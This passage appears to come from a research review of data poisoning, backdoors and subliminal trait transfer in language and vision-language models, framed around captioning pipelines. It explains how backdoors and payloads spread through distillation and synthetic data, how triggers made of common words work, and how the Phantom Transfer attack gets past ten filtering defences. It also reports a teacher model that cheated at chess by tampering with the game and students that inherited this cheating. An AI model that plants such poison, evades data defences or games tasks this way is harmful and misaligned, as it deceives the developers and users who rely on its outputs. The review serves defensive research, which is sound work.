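Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3 on sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. Some of the poison had no trigger and taught the model, for example, a wrong value for the mathematical constant e or a preference for one technology company. The rest planted backdoors using five existing methods. The researchers then gave each poisoned model ordinary prompts and measured the infection rate, the share of its outputs that contained the poison.

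The backdoors worked well on the poisoned models themselves. In 13 of 15 combinations of method and goal, the attack success rate was above 84%. But the infection rate was never higher than 0.45% for backdoors or 1.1% for the other poison, and in several cases it was zero. (The paper's text puts it below 0.1%, which its own tables contradict.)

Liang and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. They searched over 4.3 million queries from public training collections and found that between 0.00% and 0.24% concerned a poisoned topic, depending on the topic and the collection. A request for help with algebra, for example, wouldn't lead a model to disparage a politician, even if it had learned to do so. They conclude that even a 40% poisoning rate wouldn't make the poison spread, because the attacker doesn't choose the queries.

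This is convincing for backdoors with rare triggers, but less so for poison about a topic. In the largest general-purpose collection they searched, with 939,343 queries, the lowest share for any topic was 0.09%, or about 850 queries. If a poisoned model gave the attacker's answer to all of them, the next training set would contain about 850 poisoned examples and perhaps no clean ones on that topic. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. In a set of 5,000 examples, 0.09% is four or five examples, so the small scale of the experiment may have made the pipeline look safer than a full-sized one would be.

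### Text hides what probabilities reveal

Research on distillation points the same way and helps to explain why. Distillation means training a student model on a teacher's outputs, usually to get a smaller model that behaves like the larger one. The student can learn from the teacher's finished text or from the probabilities behind it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{text}=-\sum_t\log p_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{prob}=\sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

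Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the text. $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities the teacher and the student give each possible next token. The first loss trains the student to predict the token the teacher chose. The second uses KL, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the student also learns the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other tokens.

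De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 answer harmful requests. They trained student models to match the probabilities of these backdoored teachers on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. One teacher's trigger worked 93.3% of the time, but it worked only 2.0% of the time on its student, and no student exceeded 6%. The trigger words appeared in at most about 1% of the instructions, so the training data rarely showed any effect of the backdoor.

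The researchers then built triggers from three words that are each common but seldom occur together. One of these words alone doesn't change the teacher's answer, but it makes the forbidden answer slightly more probable. Over thousands of prompts, a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns this shift. Up to about 60% of the students' responses to triggered prompts showed the attacker's behaviour. The transfer weakened when the researchers removed instructions containing any of the three words.

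Backdoors can also transfer between different companies' models. One that made a Llama 2 teacher answer in French 89.8% of the time made a Mistral student do so 68.6% of the time. The harmful-request backdoor didn't really carry over between the same two models. The student complied with 20.7% of triggered requests and 21.1% of untriggered ones, so it had become less safe in general without learning the trigger.

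In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared students trained on a teacher's text with students trained to match its probabilities. The teachers, small Qwen and Gemma models, refused 98.5% to 100% of requests that contained a trigger. The students trained on prompts and number sequences chosen without regard to the triggers. Students trained on text refused 1.72% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.19% for untouched models. Students trained to match probabilities refused 20.47% on average and 85.5% in the worst case. Triggers made of common words transferred most strongly through probabilities, but students trained on text refused at most 3% of requests containing them.

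Captions are text, so a captioner's rare backdoor should mostly not pass to a successor trained on its captions of ordinary pictures. The risk is greater when a developer trains a small captioner to match a large one's probabilities. Searching the small model's captions for the backdoor's known output could also miss it. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, no student repeated the teacher's refusal sentence word for word, even when it had clearly learned to refuse.

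Traits that affect many outputs seem more likely to survive. Mansurov and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. Students trained only on those teachers' answers to unrelated questions gained an average of 4.81 percentage points on GPQA. Most of these results come from single training runs, but a student of a clean teacher, trained on the same unrelated questions, showed no gain.

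An attacker can also make a trait stronger in the student than in the teacher. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes biases such as hidden advertisements and insecure code. When the attack did not target particular tasks, the bias appeared 6.0 to 29.2 times more often in the student than in the teacher on tasks the attack had not included. The rates themselves may still be very small, but the result shows that poison does not always weaken from one generation to the next.

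### Payloads in unrelated answers

Liang and colleagues' own attack, the Virus Infection Attack, inserts the attacker's message, or payload, into clean training examples about unrelated subjects, such as a travel itinerary or a short story. The model then learns to produce the payload in many of its answers to prompts about other subjects. Ordinary poison is a separate training example about the attacker's topic, so it depends on someone asking about that topic.

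The payload's position in the text matters. Liang and colleagues look for common phrases after which the text could continue in many ways, since no single likely continuation competes with a payload inserted there. They can also have a language model write linking sentences around the payload to make it read more naturally. The table compares ordinary poison with embedded payloads, all at a dose of 2%.

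| Poison | Attack success rate on the poisoned model, ordinary and embedded | Infection rate, ordinary and embedded |
|---|---|---|
| False value for e | 100%, 89% | 0.22%, 40% |
| Preference for one company | 5%, 84% | 0.06%, 67% |
| Backdoor: answers harmful requests after a rare word | 86%, 90% | 0.05%, 65% |
| Backdoor: refuses requests after a rare word | 100%, 58% | 0.02%, 57% |
| Backdoor: negative answers after several words together | 100%, 19% | 0.45%, 61% |
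| Backdoor: refuses requests after any of several words | 97%, 43% | 0.25%, 26% |

In the first two rows, the payload was at a random place in the text, so most of the gain comes from using unrelated examples. Searching for good positions raised the infection rate further, to between 62% and 88% with the best version of the search. Payloads at the very start of an answer hardly spread.

Embedding often weakened the original attack, as the last three rows show. Mixing ordinary and embedded poison in equal parts avoided most of this loss. It kept the attack success rate at 69% or higher for every backdoor, and infection rates ranged from 25% to 79%.

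With 2% poison in the training data, more than 50% of the output contained the payload. This is surprising because a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would include the payload about 2% of the time. The paper's mathematical analysis explains why some positions work better than others, but not this amplification. One possible reason is that the 80 to 100 poisoned examples repeated a few fixed messages while everything around them varied, which made the messages the easiest thing to learn. Training on a larger and more varied set might well produce less amplification.

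The infection rate also overstates the harm, because it measures only whether the payload is present. In one generated answer, the model gave the false value of e and immediately added that this was actually the value of pi, so a successor trained on that answer would learn the correction too.

At such a high infection rate, someone who read ten captions would find the same claim in about six and notice the attack without a detector. The linking sentences make the payload harder for a filter to spot, but the infection rate fell to between 14% and 58% when they were used. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to accept a much lower rate or choose a payload that looks like description, such as calling any drink on a table by one brand's name.

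### In captioning, the pictures are the queries

The protection that Liang and colleagues found depends on the attacker having no control over the queries. This is not quite true even for text, since they list real users' questions as one source of queries, and anyone can type questions into a chatbot. Captioning probably has much less of this protection. The prompt varies little or not at all between images, so the images effectively serve as the queries, and they come from the web.

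A picture can put a false caption in the next training set if it contains a backdoored captioner's trigger or misleads a clean captioner. A language model's rare trigger, by contrast, would have no effect because it would never appear in a prompt.

The infection rate is also a poor guide to the damage in this case. If a backdoored captioner mislabels every dog, and dogs appear in 0.1% of captions, its infection rate is about 0.1%, even though all the captions that should teach an image generator the word "dog" would be wrong. That rate is lower than some of the rates that Liang and colleagues count as a failure to spread.

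No published experiment tests this reasoning on captions, but *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) tests a similar case with image classifiers. The attacker added a trigger to some of the images used to distill a clean teacher, and manipulated those images so that the teacher would give them the attacker's label. The student learned to connect the trigger with that label, while the teacher remained unaffected. Ma concludes that a trustworthy teacher is not enough protection if outsiders can supply the images.

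This makes it more plausible that a VLM trained on false captions would learn the alteration as a trigger. An attacker could make the trigger easier to learn by adding the same small mark to every altered statue, and later use the mark on any picture. There is no test yet of whether a large VLM would learn to connect the mark with the word "cat" from the few marked pictures an outsider could get into a crawl.

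### Poison passed on through generated images

An image generator can pass poison to models trained on its pictures. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, studied this with generators that supply extra pictures for training image classifiers. The attacker poisons the generator's training data by adding a faint pattern to the pictures of one class, such as golf balls, and leaves the labels correct. The generator then produces correctly labelled pictures of golf balls that contain the pattern, and a classifier trained on them learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a golf ball. The attacker can then add the pattern to any picture to have it classified as a golf ball.

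This attack works with ordinary prompts. A developer who wants pictures of ten classes has to ask for all ten, including the poisoned one. In Liang and colleagues' terms, the queries cover the poison completely.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained each generator from scratch and then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. For comparison, they put the same triggers directly into real training pictures, keeping the poisoned share of the classifier's data the same.

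| Trigger | All pictures of the class poisoned: direct, through the generator | Half of them poisoned: direct, through the generator |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 97%, 100% | 91%, 76% |
| LC | 67%, 72% | 36%, 14% |
| Narcissus | 99%, 63% | 98%, 59% |
| COMBAT | 98%, 75% | 93%, 64% |

SIG, a simple pattern of stripes, passed through the generator best. Triggers with finer detail lost more of their effect, presumably because the generator reproduced them less exactly. Poisoning only half of the class usually weakened the indirect attack more than the direct one, because the generator then added the trigger less consistently. Classifiers trained with the generated data were slightly more accurate on clean pictures (about 94.2% to 94.6%, against 93.8% without it), so a developer would have a reason to keep using the generator.

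Planting the trigger in a finished generator, which is what most people start from, is harder. When the researchers simply fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures with the COMBAT trigger, the classifier's attack success rate was 2.5%. The generator's earlier training made the new pattern hard to learn, and the compression and noise removal inside the model smoothed away the pattern's fine details. A sturdier trigger and a modified training objective raised the rate to 46.5%, and the stripes reached 63.7%. In these tests the researchers also made the triggers somewhat stronger than in training, which helps the attacker.

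Lu and colleagues tested only whether poison passes from a generator to a classifier, and the classifier produces no training data for other models. Captions played almost no part because each was just a class name. The result is still relevant to VLMs because developers could caption generated pictures and train VLMs on them. Like other clean-label poison, the trigger would survive recaptioning.

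Researchers have also planted backdoors in ControlNets, which are add-ons that let a user steer a diffusion model with an outline or a pose. Poisoning 1% of the data used to fine-tune the add-on can be enough to make it produce the attacker's content when a visual trigger appears in the input. This shows how a generator can be compromised, but not that a later model would inherit the poison, because nobody trained one on the pictures. The attack also depends on a rare trigger, so a developer who gives the generator outlines without it would get clean pictures.

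### When poison grows and when it fades

A simple recurrence shows what has to happen for poison to last. Let $p_t$ be the poisoned share of the training set for generation $t$, let $h(p_t)$ be the infection rate of the model trained on it, and let $s$ be the share of the next training set that this model writes. If the rest of the next set is clean, then

$$p_{t+1}=s\,h(p_t)$$

Suppose 2% of the first training set is poisoned and the resulting model writes a tenth of the next one. Some of the embedded attacks reached an infection rate of 0.58, which would poison 0.1 × 0.58 = 5.8% of the next set, nearly three times the original share. The highest rate for an ordinary backdoor was 0.0045, which would poison 0.045%, about 1/44 of the original share.

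The poison grows when $s$ is larger than $p_t/h(p_t)$. For the embedded attack, this threshold is 0.02/0.58, so the poison grows if the poisoned model writes more than about 3.4% of the next training set. For the ordinary backdoor, the threshold is 0.02/0.0045, or about 4.4. Since $s$ can't exceed 1, this backdoor would shrink even if the poisoned model wrote the whole set. In both cases, the poisoned share of a training set can't exceed $s$, because only the part the model wrote contains poison.

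The calculation is reliable for only one step. Liang and colleagues measured infection rates in models they had poisoned themselves, and those models' successors may behave differently. The payload might reach a successor paraphrased or with corrections attached, and filters would remove some of it. Calculating a second step would require the infection rate of a model that had inherited its poison, which the paper doesn't report.

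An appendix to the paper tracks the attack success rate over five generations of models, each fine-tuned on text from the one before. The rate fell sharply after the first generation with ordinary poison, but stayed stable and sometimes rose with embedded payloads. This is the only experiment described here that follows planted poison through more than two generations, and it is reported in a single paragraph and a graph. The appendix doesn't mention mixing in fresh data between generations, so it seems to test the case where $s$ is 1, which is the most favourable for the attacker.

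In captioning, $s$ can be very high. GPT-4.1 wrote every caption for Lens, and model-written captions make up about 45% of the pre-training mix for FireRed-Image-Edit. But both are image tools, and neither writes captions for the next model. The recurrence better fits a line of VLMs in which each model captions the images used to train the next.

For captions, the recurrence also needs a term for the pictures that outsiders supply. If a share $q$ of the pictures in the crawl are altered, and the captioner mislabels a share $m$ of those, then for small shares

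$$p_{t+1}\approx s\,\big(h(p_t)+q\,m\big)$$

The added term doesn't depend on the previous generation. Suppose 0.01% of the pictures in a crawl of 400 million are altered, and the captioner writes all the captions and mislabels 45% of the altered pictures. Each new dataset then contains 18,000 false captions, even if no poison passes from one model to the next. Altered pictures can stay on the web for years, so every new captioner will process them. Some will fail against captioners with different encoders, but M-Attack fooled models that weren't used to compute it. The poison may well last longer in the pictures than in the models.

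Poison can also persist through weights, because developers often build a new model by continuing to train an old one. The recurrence does not include this route. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of bias in language models trained on their own output, separates the effects of data and weights by comparing two training setups. In one, each round starts again from the model trained on human text, so only the new synthetic data can carry a bias forward. In the other, each round starts from the previous round's model and inherits its weights as well. Nobody planted the biases in this study, but the same comparison would show whether replacing the captions could clean the models descended from a poisoned captioner, or whether developers would need to start again from a clean model.

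### Loops in which people choose the data

Models that train repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate even without an attacker. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how small errors build up until the output drifts away from the real data, typically within a few generations when too little new real data is added. Captioning is a more open loop, because each round can bring in new photographs and only the text comes from a model. The new photographs should slow the drift, but they also give an attacker another chance to add poison each round.

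Many loops include a step in which users or a judging model select the best outputs for further training. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analysed what happens when some of those who choose are malicious. They imagine a company that recruits people to pick bad pictures on a rival's platform. If users choose from a very large number of samples, and the model trains only on their choices, the generator changes in each round according to

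$$g_{t+1}(x)=g_t(x)\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{g_t}[e^{r}]}+\varphi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{g_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is how often generation $t$ produces the picture $x$, and $\varphi$ is the malicious share of the users. The functions $r$ and $\tilde r$ score how much ordinary and malicious users like a picture, and $\mathbb{E}_{g_t}$ is the average over the generator's pictures. A picture becomes more common when the bracket is larger than 1, meaning that the two groups together choose it more often than they would by chance.

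Suppose an attacker wants the prompt "cat" to produce statues. Ordinary users prefer a cat to a statue by odds of $R$ to 1, and malicious users prefer the statue by the same odds. While statues are still rare, the formula multiplies their share in each round by about $(1-\varphi)/R+\varphi R$, which is larger than 1 when the malicious users' share of the choices, $\varphi$, exceeds $1/(R+1)$. At odds of 3 to 1, they would have to make more than a quarter of the choices. If users choose between only two pictures at a time, the threshold in the same model is one half, whatever the odds. An attacker with a few fake accounts would fail in either case.

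An attacker could do much better by misleading a judging model. When a VLM does the choosing, one weakness affects every comparison where the attacker exploits it, and the attacker doesn't need to recruit anyone. Wei and Zhang did not study this case. An outsider would still have to influence the pictures the judge compares, and in such a loop these come from the generator, so a backdoored judge would be a more realistic threat than an altered photograph.

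Real data helps in these loops, but doesn't guarantee safety. In the long run, Wei and Zhang's bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{g_t}[e^{r}]\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{data}[e^{r}]+\frac{\varphi}{1-s}\,\text{Cov}_{min}$$

where $s$ is again the synthetic share of each training set (the paper writes it in terms of a ratio, $\lambda = s/(1-s)$). The left side measures how much ordinary users like the generator's pictures, and the first term on the right is the same measure for real ones. $\text{Cov}_{min}$ is the lowest covariance in any round between the two groups' preferences. If malicious users tend to like what ordinary users dislike, it is negative, and the generator may end up worse than the real data. With half real data, the possible loss is $2\varphi$ times the size of the covariance, and with a tenth it is $10\varphi$ times. The bound only limits the damage and doesn't show that the damage will happen.

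The result also assumes that the real data is clean. A crawled photograph with a model-written caption would not count as clean data, because the caption is the part under attack. To benefit from real data in a captioning pipeline, a developer would need captions that people had written or checked.

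## Traits passed on through annotations that look clean

Someone who compares captions with pictures can find a statue captioned "cat". The same check can miss subliminal learning, which can happen even when the data is accurate. Most of the evidence for subliminal learning concerns animal preferences, which are harmless and easy to measure.

### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed every output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but was never given the instruction about owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) relates that the student picked the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers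 fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

The teacher and student had to share a base model. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give an argument that helps to explain this. Suppose the base model has weights $\theta_0$, and acquiring the preference moved the teacher a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $u$, so that $\theta_T=\theta_0+\varepsilon u$. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by $\delta$. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

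$$\|\theta_0+\delta-\theta_T\|^2-\|\theta_0-\theta_T\|^2=\|\delta\|^2-2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}u$$

If $\delta$ points even slightly in the direction $u$ and the step is small enough, the right side is negative and the student moves closer to the teacher. It may then resemble the teacher in other respects, including its favourite animal. The argument shows that transfer can happen but doesn't guarantee it. It also doesn't cover two models with different bases, because their weights don't correspond.

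Many captioning pipelines don't meet this condition. For example, an image generator trained from scratch on GPT-4.1's captions shares no weights with GPT-4.1. But Qwen models are among the most common captioners, and a developer who captions images with one and fine-tunes another copy of the same model on the captions would meet the condition.

### True sentences, skills and backdoors

Unlike a random number, a caption has to describe something, so Gisler, He and Qiu tested sentences whose meaning was fixed. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

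Students of a teacher instructed to love dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher without that instruction. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Even when the teachers paraphrased insults to their favourite animals, the students came to prefer dolphins (by 18.1 points) and eagles (by 12.8).

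Of the tests here, this one comes closest to using accurate captions, because the teacher could influence only the wording. But it involved one small text model, and no person checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, so some may differ slightly in meaning from the originals.

Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits. One teacher counted letters with 95.2% accuracy. Training a student on this teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never for prompts with a man's name. A third teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9%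 for the original model.

The last two students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which written captions don't contain. In a harder task, predicting the outputs of a randomly generated function, a student trained on probabilities partly succeeded, but one trained on text learned only the answer format. A large amount of text can still be enough. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred the French backdoor through 4.5 million sampled number sequences, 50 times as many as in the version with probabilities, though they had planted the backdoor in that teacher by a different method.

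### A steering vector or an artefact of cheap training

Two papers from June 2026 offer what look like rival explanations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when software adds it to the model's internal state. They measured the shift that the instruction caused in the teacher:

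$$v_{teacher}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{trait}\oplus x)-h(s_{neutral}\oplus x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $x$ is a prompt, and $s_{trait}$ and $s_{neutral}$ are instructions with and without the preference. They measured the student's vector in the same way, by comparing its internal state before and after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, the student's vector grew steadily more similar to the teacher's during training.

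They then tested whether the vectors caused the effect. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the instruction, students trained on its numbers acquired the preference. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed over half of the acquired behaviour. The vector also helped predict which preferences would transfer. Adding it directly failed to make four of the 16 animals Qwen's favourite, and students didn't acquire a preference for those four either.

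Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in their title that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap way of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the addition can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Much lower or higher ranks weakened the effect, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

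The effect also depended on the system prompt, the text placed before each conversation. Qwen's standard system prompt tells the model that it is Qwen. Students fine-tuned with that prompt at rank 32 named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the prompt was present and in 12.9% when it was absent, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

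These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Blank and colleagues explain what the student learns, while Nief and colleagues study the conditions under which this learning happens. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights of three models. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in the LoRA update reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64, as one would expect if the student learns a steering vector. The effect of a vector added in every situation would not depend on the system prompt, but the student may learn to add the vector only when its input contains words familiar from training.

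Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a steering vector for the random-function task. It matched the student on inputs within the training range but did much worse outside it, so the student had learned more than one vector could express. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) found a preference for cats in students after training all their weights. An image generator that used two such students to read its prompts drew cats 21.4 percentage points more often on one prompt, compared with 9.9 for LoRA students. The test was small, but it suggests that the effect isn't purely a product of LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the strong results from GPT models can't settle the question.

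The dependence on wording may matter in captioning, where a script often sends the same prompt with every image. If a developer trained a new captioner on those prompts and captions and then used it with the same prompt, any trait it had acquired would be most likely to appear.

### Related traits can gain more than the teacher's own

A test for the teacher's exact preference can miss what the student has acquired. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities to love and measured how each student's answers changed for all 30:

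$$SL(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\log\frac{p_{student}(z'\mid q)}{p_{base}(z'\mid q)}$$

Here $z$ is the teacher's favourite, $z'$ is a possible answer, and $q$ is a question such as "What's your favourite colour?" A positive value means training made the answer $z'$ more likely.

In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 56.4%, an answer from the same group did, such as another shade of red. When the teacher's favourite was vermilion, the student's log-probability for "red" ended 10.89 higher than a control student's, and "scarlet" ended 6.21 higher. "Vermilion" gained only 0.16, making it about 1.17 times as likely as in the control. An answer can become thousands of times more likely and still be rare, so large gains don't always change a model's output. But the overall pattern also held when the researchers compared final probabilities.

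The pattern appeared in five models from four families, and the training data included number sequences, chemical symbols and computer code. One was Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM that developers use for captioning, though Zhao and Zhong tested it only on text. Each student had the same base model as its teacher.

This makes subliminal learning an imprecise tool for an attacker. A captioner given a preference for one brand of drink might produce a successor that favours a better-known rival. A developer looking for the trait would need to test for a range of related answers.

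### Preferences passed on through counting shapes

Two studies from November 2026 extend the research to images. Neither trained a student on ordinary captions.

Hatami and colleagues used four VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a teacher to choose one animal whenever it was given two pictures and asked, for example, which it would use for a poster. They trained a control teacher on the same pairs to choose that animal only half the time. They then gave both teachers pictures of one to eight coloured shapes. Each teacher had to write eight numbers from a range determined by the number of shapes. For four shapes, for example, any numbers from 25 to 49 were correct.

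The researchers kept only pictures for which both teachers had counted correctly and followed the format. They trained two students on 8,000 of these pictures, one with each teacher's numbers. Both students started from the teachers' base model and were trained on the same pictures and prompts, none of which contained animals. The teachers' numbers were also very similar. In one run with a lion-loving teacher, they matched in about 69% of positions.

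The students then chose among pictures of six animals. The largest effect was for pandas in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the student chose pandas 40.42% of the time, compared with 30.50% for the control student, a difference of 9.92 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.83 to 12.08). In that test, the teacher had always written the most probable numbers. When it sampled numbers in proportion to their probabilities, the panda effect fell to 1.58 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest effect was 6.00 points, for dolphins.

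These effects are modest compared with the preferences of the 3-billion-parameter teachers, which chose their favourite at least 98% of the time in the runs in the paper's tables. The students could still identify the animals almost perfectly, so the training had changed their choices but not their ability to recognise pictures.

The effect was sometimes stronger with more data. The gain for pandas rose from 3.17 points with 512 training examples to 9.92 with 8,000. Other combinations of model and animal showed no steady increase. The larger datasets also meant more training steps, so it's unclear whether the extra data or the extra training strengthened the effect.

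Preferences about faces transferred less reliably. For five features, including beards, hats and open mouths, the gains in the 2-billion-parameter model ranged from 1.33 to 3.50 points, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. In a deployed model, a preference about faces would be more worrying than one for pandas, because it could affect how the model treats people.

The most relevant result for captioning may be that a student picked up some of its teacher's vocabulary from numbers alone. Hatami and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, removed the animals' names, and measured how many words the students' explanations shared with the teacher's. On a scale from 0 to 100, the panda teacher's student scored 8.14 and the control student scored 4.92. When all three models had chosen the same picture, the scores were 14.45 and 8.82. The overlap was still small, and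 the explanations were used to test the models, not to train them.

### From number sequences to pictures of cats

Amjith and colleagues trained students on text alone and then looked for effects on images. Each teacher was a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B instructed to love one of 35 things, such as cats, the colour teal or stained glass. Each student trained on 100,000 number sequences.

The researchers first examined how the students represented unrelated images, such as clouds and landscapes. They measured how far those representations had moved towards images of the trait:

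$$\Delta_t=\frac{\langle \bar h_S-\bar h_{ref},\ \hat d_t\rangle}{\|d_t\|}$$

$\bar h_S$ and $\bar h_{ref}$ are the average representations of the unrelated images in the student and the original model. For cats, $d_t$ runs from the average representation of other animals to that of cats, and $\hat d_t$ is $d_t$ scaled to length 1. A value of 100% would mean that the average representation of clouds had moved as far towards cats as cats are from other animals.

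The average shift was 5.44% for students of teachers instructed to love an animal or a colour, and 53 of the 56 students in the main test moved towards their teacher's trait. Students of teachers without such an instruction barely shifted. A second VLM, Molmo2, gave similar results. The part of each model that first processes pictures was unchanged, so the shift came from the language model.

Amjith and colleagues then tested the students in an image generator, Qwen-Image 2.1. Its text encoder, Qwen3-VL-8B, turns a user's prompt into numbers for the diffusion model. They replaced this encoder with a student and left the rest of the generator unchanged. For prompts that didn't specify an animal, such as "A predator", the generator drew the student's animal 4.2 to 9.4 percentage points more often than with the original encoder. On one prompt used for both cats and lions, each student made only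 its own animal appear more often.

Colours, patterns and art styles hardly appeared in the pictures, although the students' representations had shifted towards them too. The researchers explain this by showing that much of the student's change is roughly the same vector added to every word. The animal in a picture depends on the whole prompt, so a small shift in every word can change it, but the colour of a dress depends mainly on the word "dress", where the shift is too weak. This supports the steering-vector explanation and suggests a limit on what an attacker could change in a generator this way.

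Whether the teacher loved or hated cats mattered less than the fact that its opinion was about cats. Students of a cat-loving teacher made the generator draw more cats, by 16.5 points for prompts about a loved animal and 25.2 points for prompts about a hated one. Students of a cat-hating teacher also made it draw more cats, by 7.8 and 15.1 points. A poisoner who wanted a generator to make a politician look bad might only make the politician appear more often.

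The paper used captioning only as a test. When captioning unrelated images, the students gave their own trait a higher probability than students with other traits gave it. In series of pictures that gradually became clearer, 26 of 30 students named their own trait earlier than students with other traits did. A captioner with such a bias might mistake blurry animals for cats more often, which would put visible mistakes in its captions. For the captioning test, the paper reports probabilities but not how many captions changed.

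The experiment matters for current pipelines because the same model can serve as both text encoder and captioner. Qwen-Image 2.1 uses Qwen3-VL-8B to encode prompts, and JoyAI-Image's developers use it to write captions. If a developer fine-tuned the text encoder on captions from another copy of the same model, the two would share a base. It is unclear whether a trait would then pass through the captions, because a picture largely determines its caption, while a model generating number sequences can produce almost any output.

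### A deliberate attack across model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into an attack that works even when the teacher and student don't share a base model. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns linked to the target, or in which a judge model detected any positive sentiment towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

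The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and the students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. The four targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The attack success rate was the share of 50 questions about favourites that the student answered by naming the target. It was close to zero after training on clean data and substantially higher after training on poisoned data for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. When GPT-4.1 was trained on Gemma-3's data with a random tenth of the examples deleted, the rate was still 80% for Reagan and 64% for Catholicism.

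Draganov and colleagues tested ten defences that work on the data before training, and used random deletion as a comparison. In some of the defences, the defender knew the target and the method of attack. The table shows the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini with data from Gemma-3.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% of examples at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
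| Delete examples with unusually frequent words | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| The same, compared with a clean copy of the dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| A judging model looks for suspicious themes | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| The same, with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four methods that look for outliers (lowest and highest result) | 50% to 72% | 64% to 82% | 49% to 76% | 30% to 36% |
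| A classifier trained on poison for these four targets | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The four outlier methods are activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest. They convert each example into a list of numbers and look for unusual groups or individual outliers. Little stood out in the main datasets, because every example came from the same poisoned teacher.

The word-based filters and the filters that used a model as a judge removed at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they removed from clean data. Both kinds were built well enough to remove every poisoned example in a standard backdoor attack that inserts a strange word. The trained classifier is a weaker test than its description suggests, because it was right only about 30% of the time when choosing among five classes, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

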